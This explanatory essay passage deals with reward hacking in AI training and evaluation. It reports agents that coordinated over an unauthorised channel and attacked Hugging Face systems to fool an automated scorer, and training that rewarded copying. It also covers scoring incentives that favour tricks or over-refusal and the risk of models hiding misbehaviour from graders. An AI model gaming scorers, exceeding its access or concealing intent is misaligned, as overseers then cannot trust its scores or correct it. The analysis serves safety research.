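METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model did within the rules, but gives no credit to a model that could have solved a task honestly and took a shortcut. Counting it as success measures something closer to the ability to obtain a passing score. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. A reward designer must also choose how to score cheating, and the model then learns from that choice.

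### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get a passing score, rather than to steal the answers.

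OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* instead emphasizes the agents' attempts to cheat by finding solutions online. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would stop an agent trying to copy them but not one trying to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues worked from over a thousand transcripts and the agents' own written reasoning, which makes their account of the motive fairly credible. However, they had only six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

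OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library gained access to the original and copied it. The scorer rewarded the copying, which reinforced it. In a later review, OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The company says it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed. It adds that cheating is hard to separate from acceptable shortcuts, because a clever shortcut is sometimes what a user wants.

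The test gave the agents little reason to stop, and unlike the delivery robot, they had no option to decline a job. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their channel came from this group. If an impossible task scores 0 for an honest report and 1 for a successful trick, a trick with any chance of working has the higher expected score.

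A designer could give 0.3 points for reporting that a task can't be done and take away 1 point for detected cheating. Cheating would then be worth trying only if it succeeded more than 65% of the time. But an agent with only a 20% chance of solving a hard task honestly would also do better by calling it impossible, which is another form of over-refusal. The designer would have to check such reports, but for many hard tasks she doesn't know whether they can be done either.

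### Keeping the reasoning away from the grader

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the investigators of the July attack relied on that text. A penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating would be easy to add, but penalising visible signs of bad intent can hide them without removing the behaviour.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September 2026 therefore recommend withholding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, penalising attempts to exploit the test environment, and cleaning up training data so that hacks don't earn reward. The rule about reasoning is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research reports that graders had access to the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and its reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis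 of the consequences.

METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less openly, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer recorded violations would be a good sign in the delivery robot, but a model that can recognise a test might be either behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.

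### Everyday conduct

Developers have good reasons to keep using these methods. RLHF has become a standard way to train conversational models, and it lets them learn qualities, such as helpfulness, that nobody can write as a formula. *BeaverTails* (2023) reported that Safe RLHF lowered the harm scores of a small model, Alpaca-7B, on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, though those scores came from a cost model. In 2024, rule-based rewards improved the balance between safety and usefulness.

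More recent evidence suggests that repairing the reward is worthwhile. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, closing the loopholes prevented the wider misbehaviour without any added penalty for blackmail or for framing a colleague. OpenAI describes the July attack as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very long runs and messages between agents. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. This is encouraging for users, but the improvement came from those instructions and software, so the training had left the tendency in place.

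In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also says that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access.
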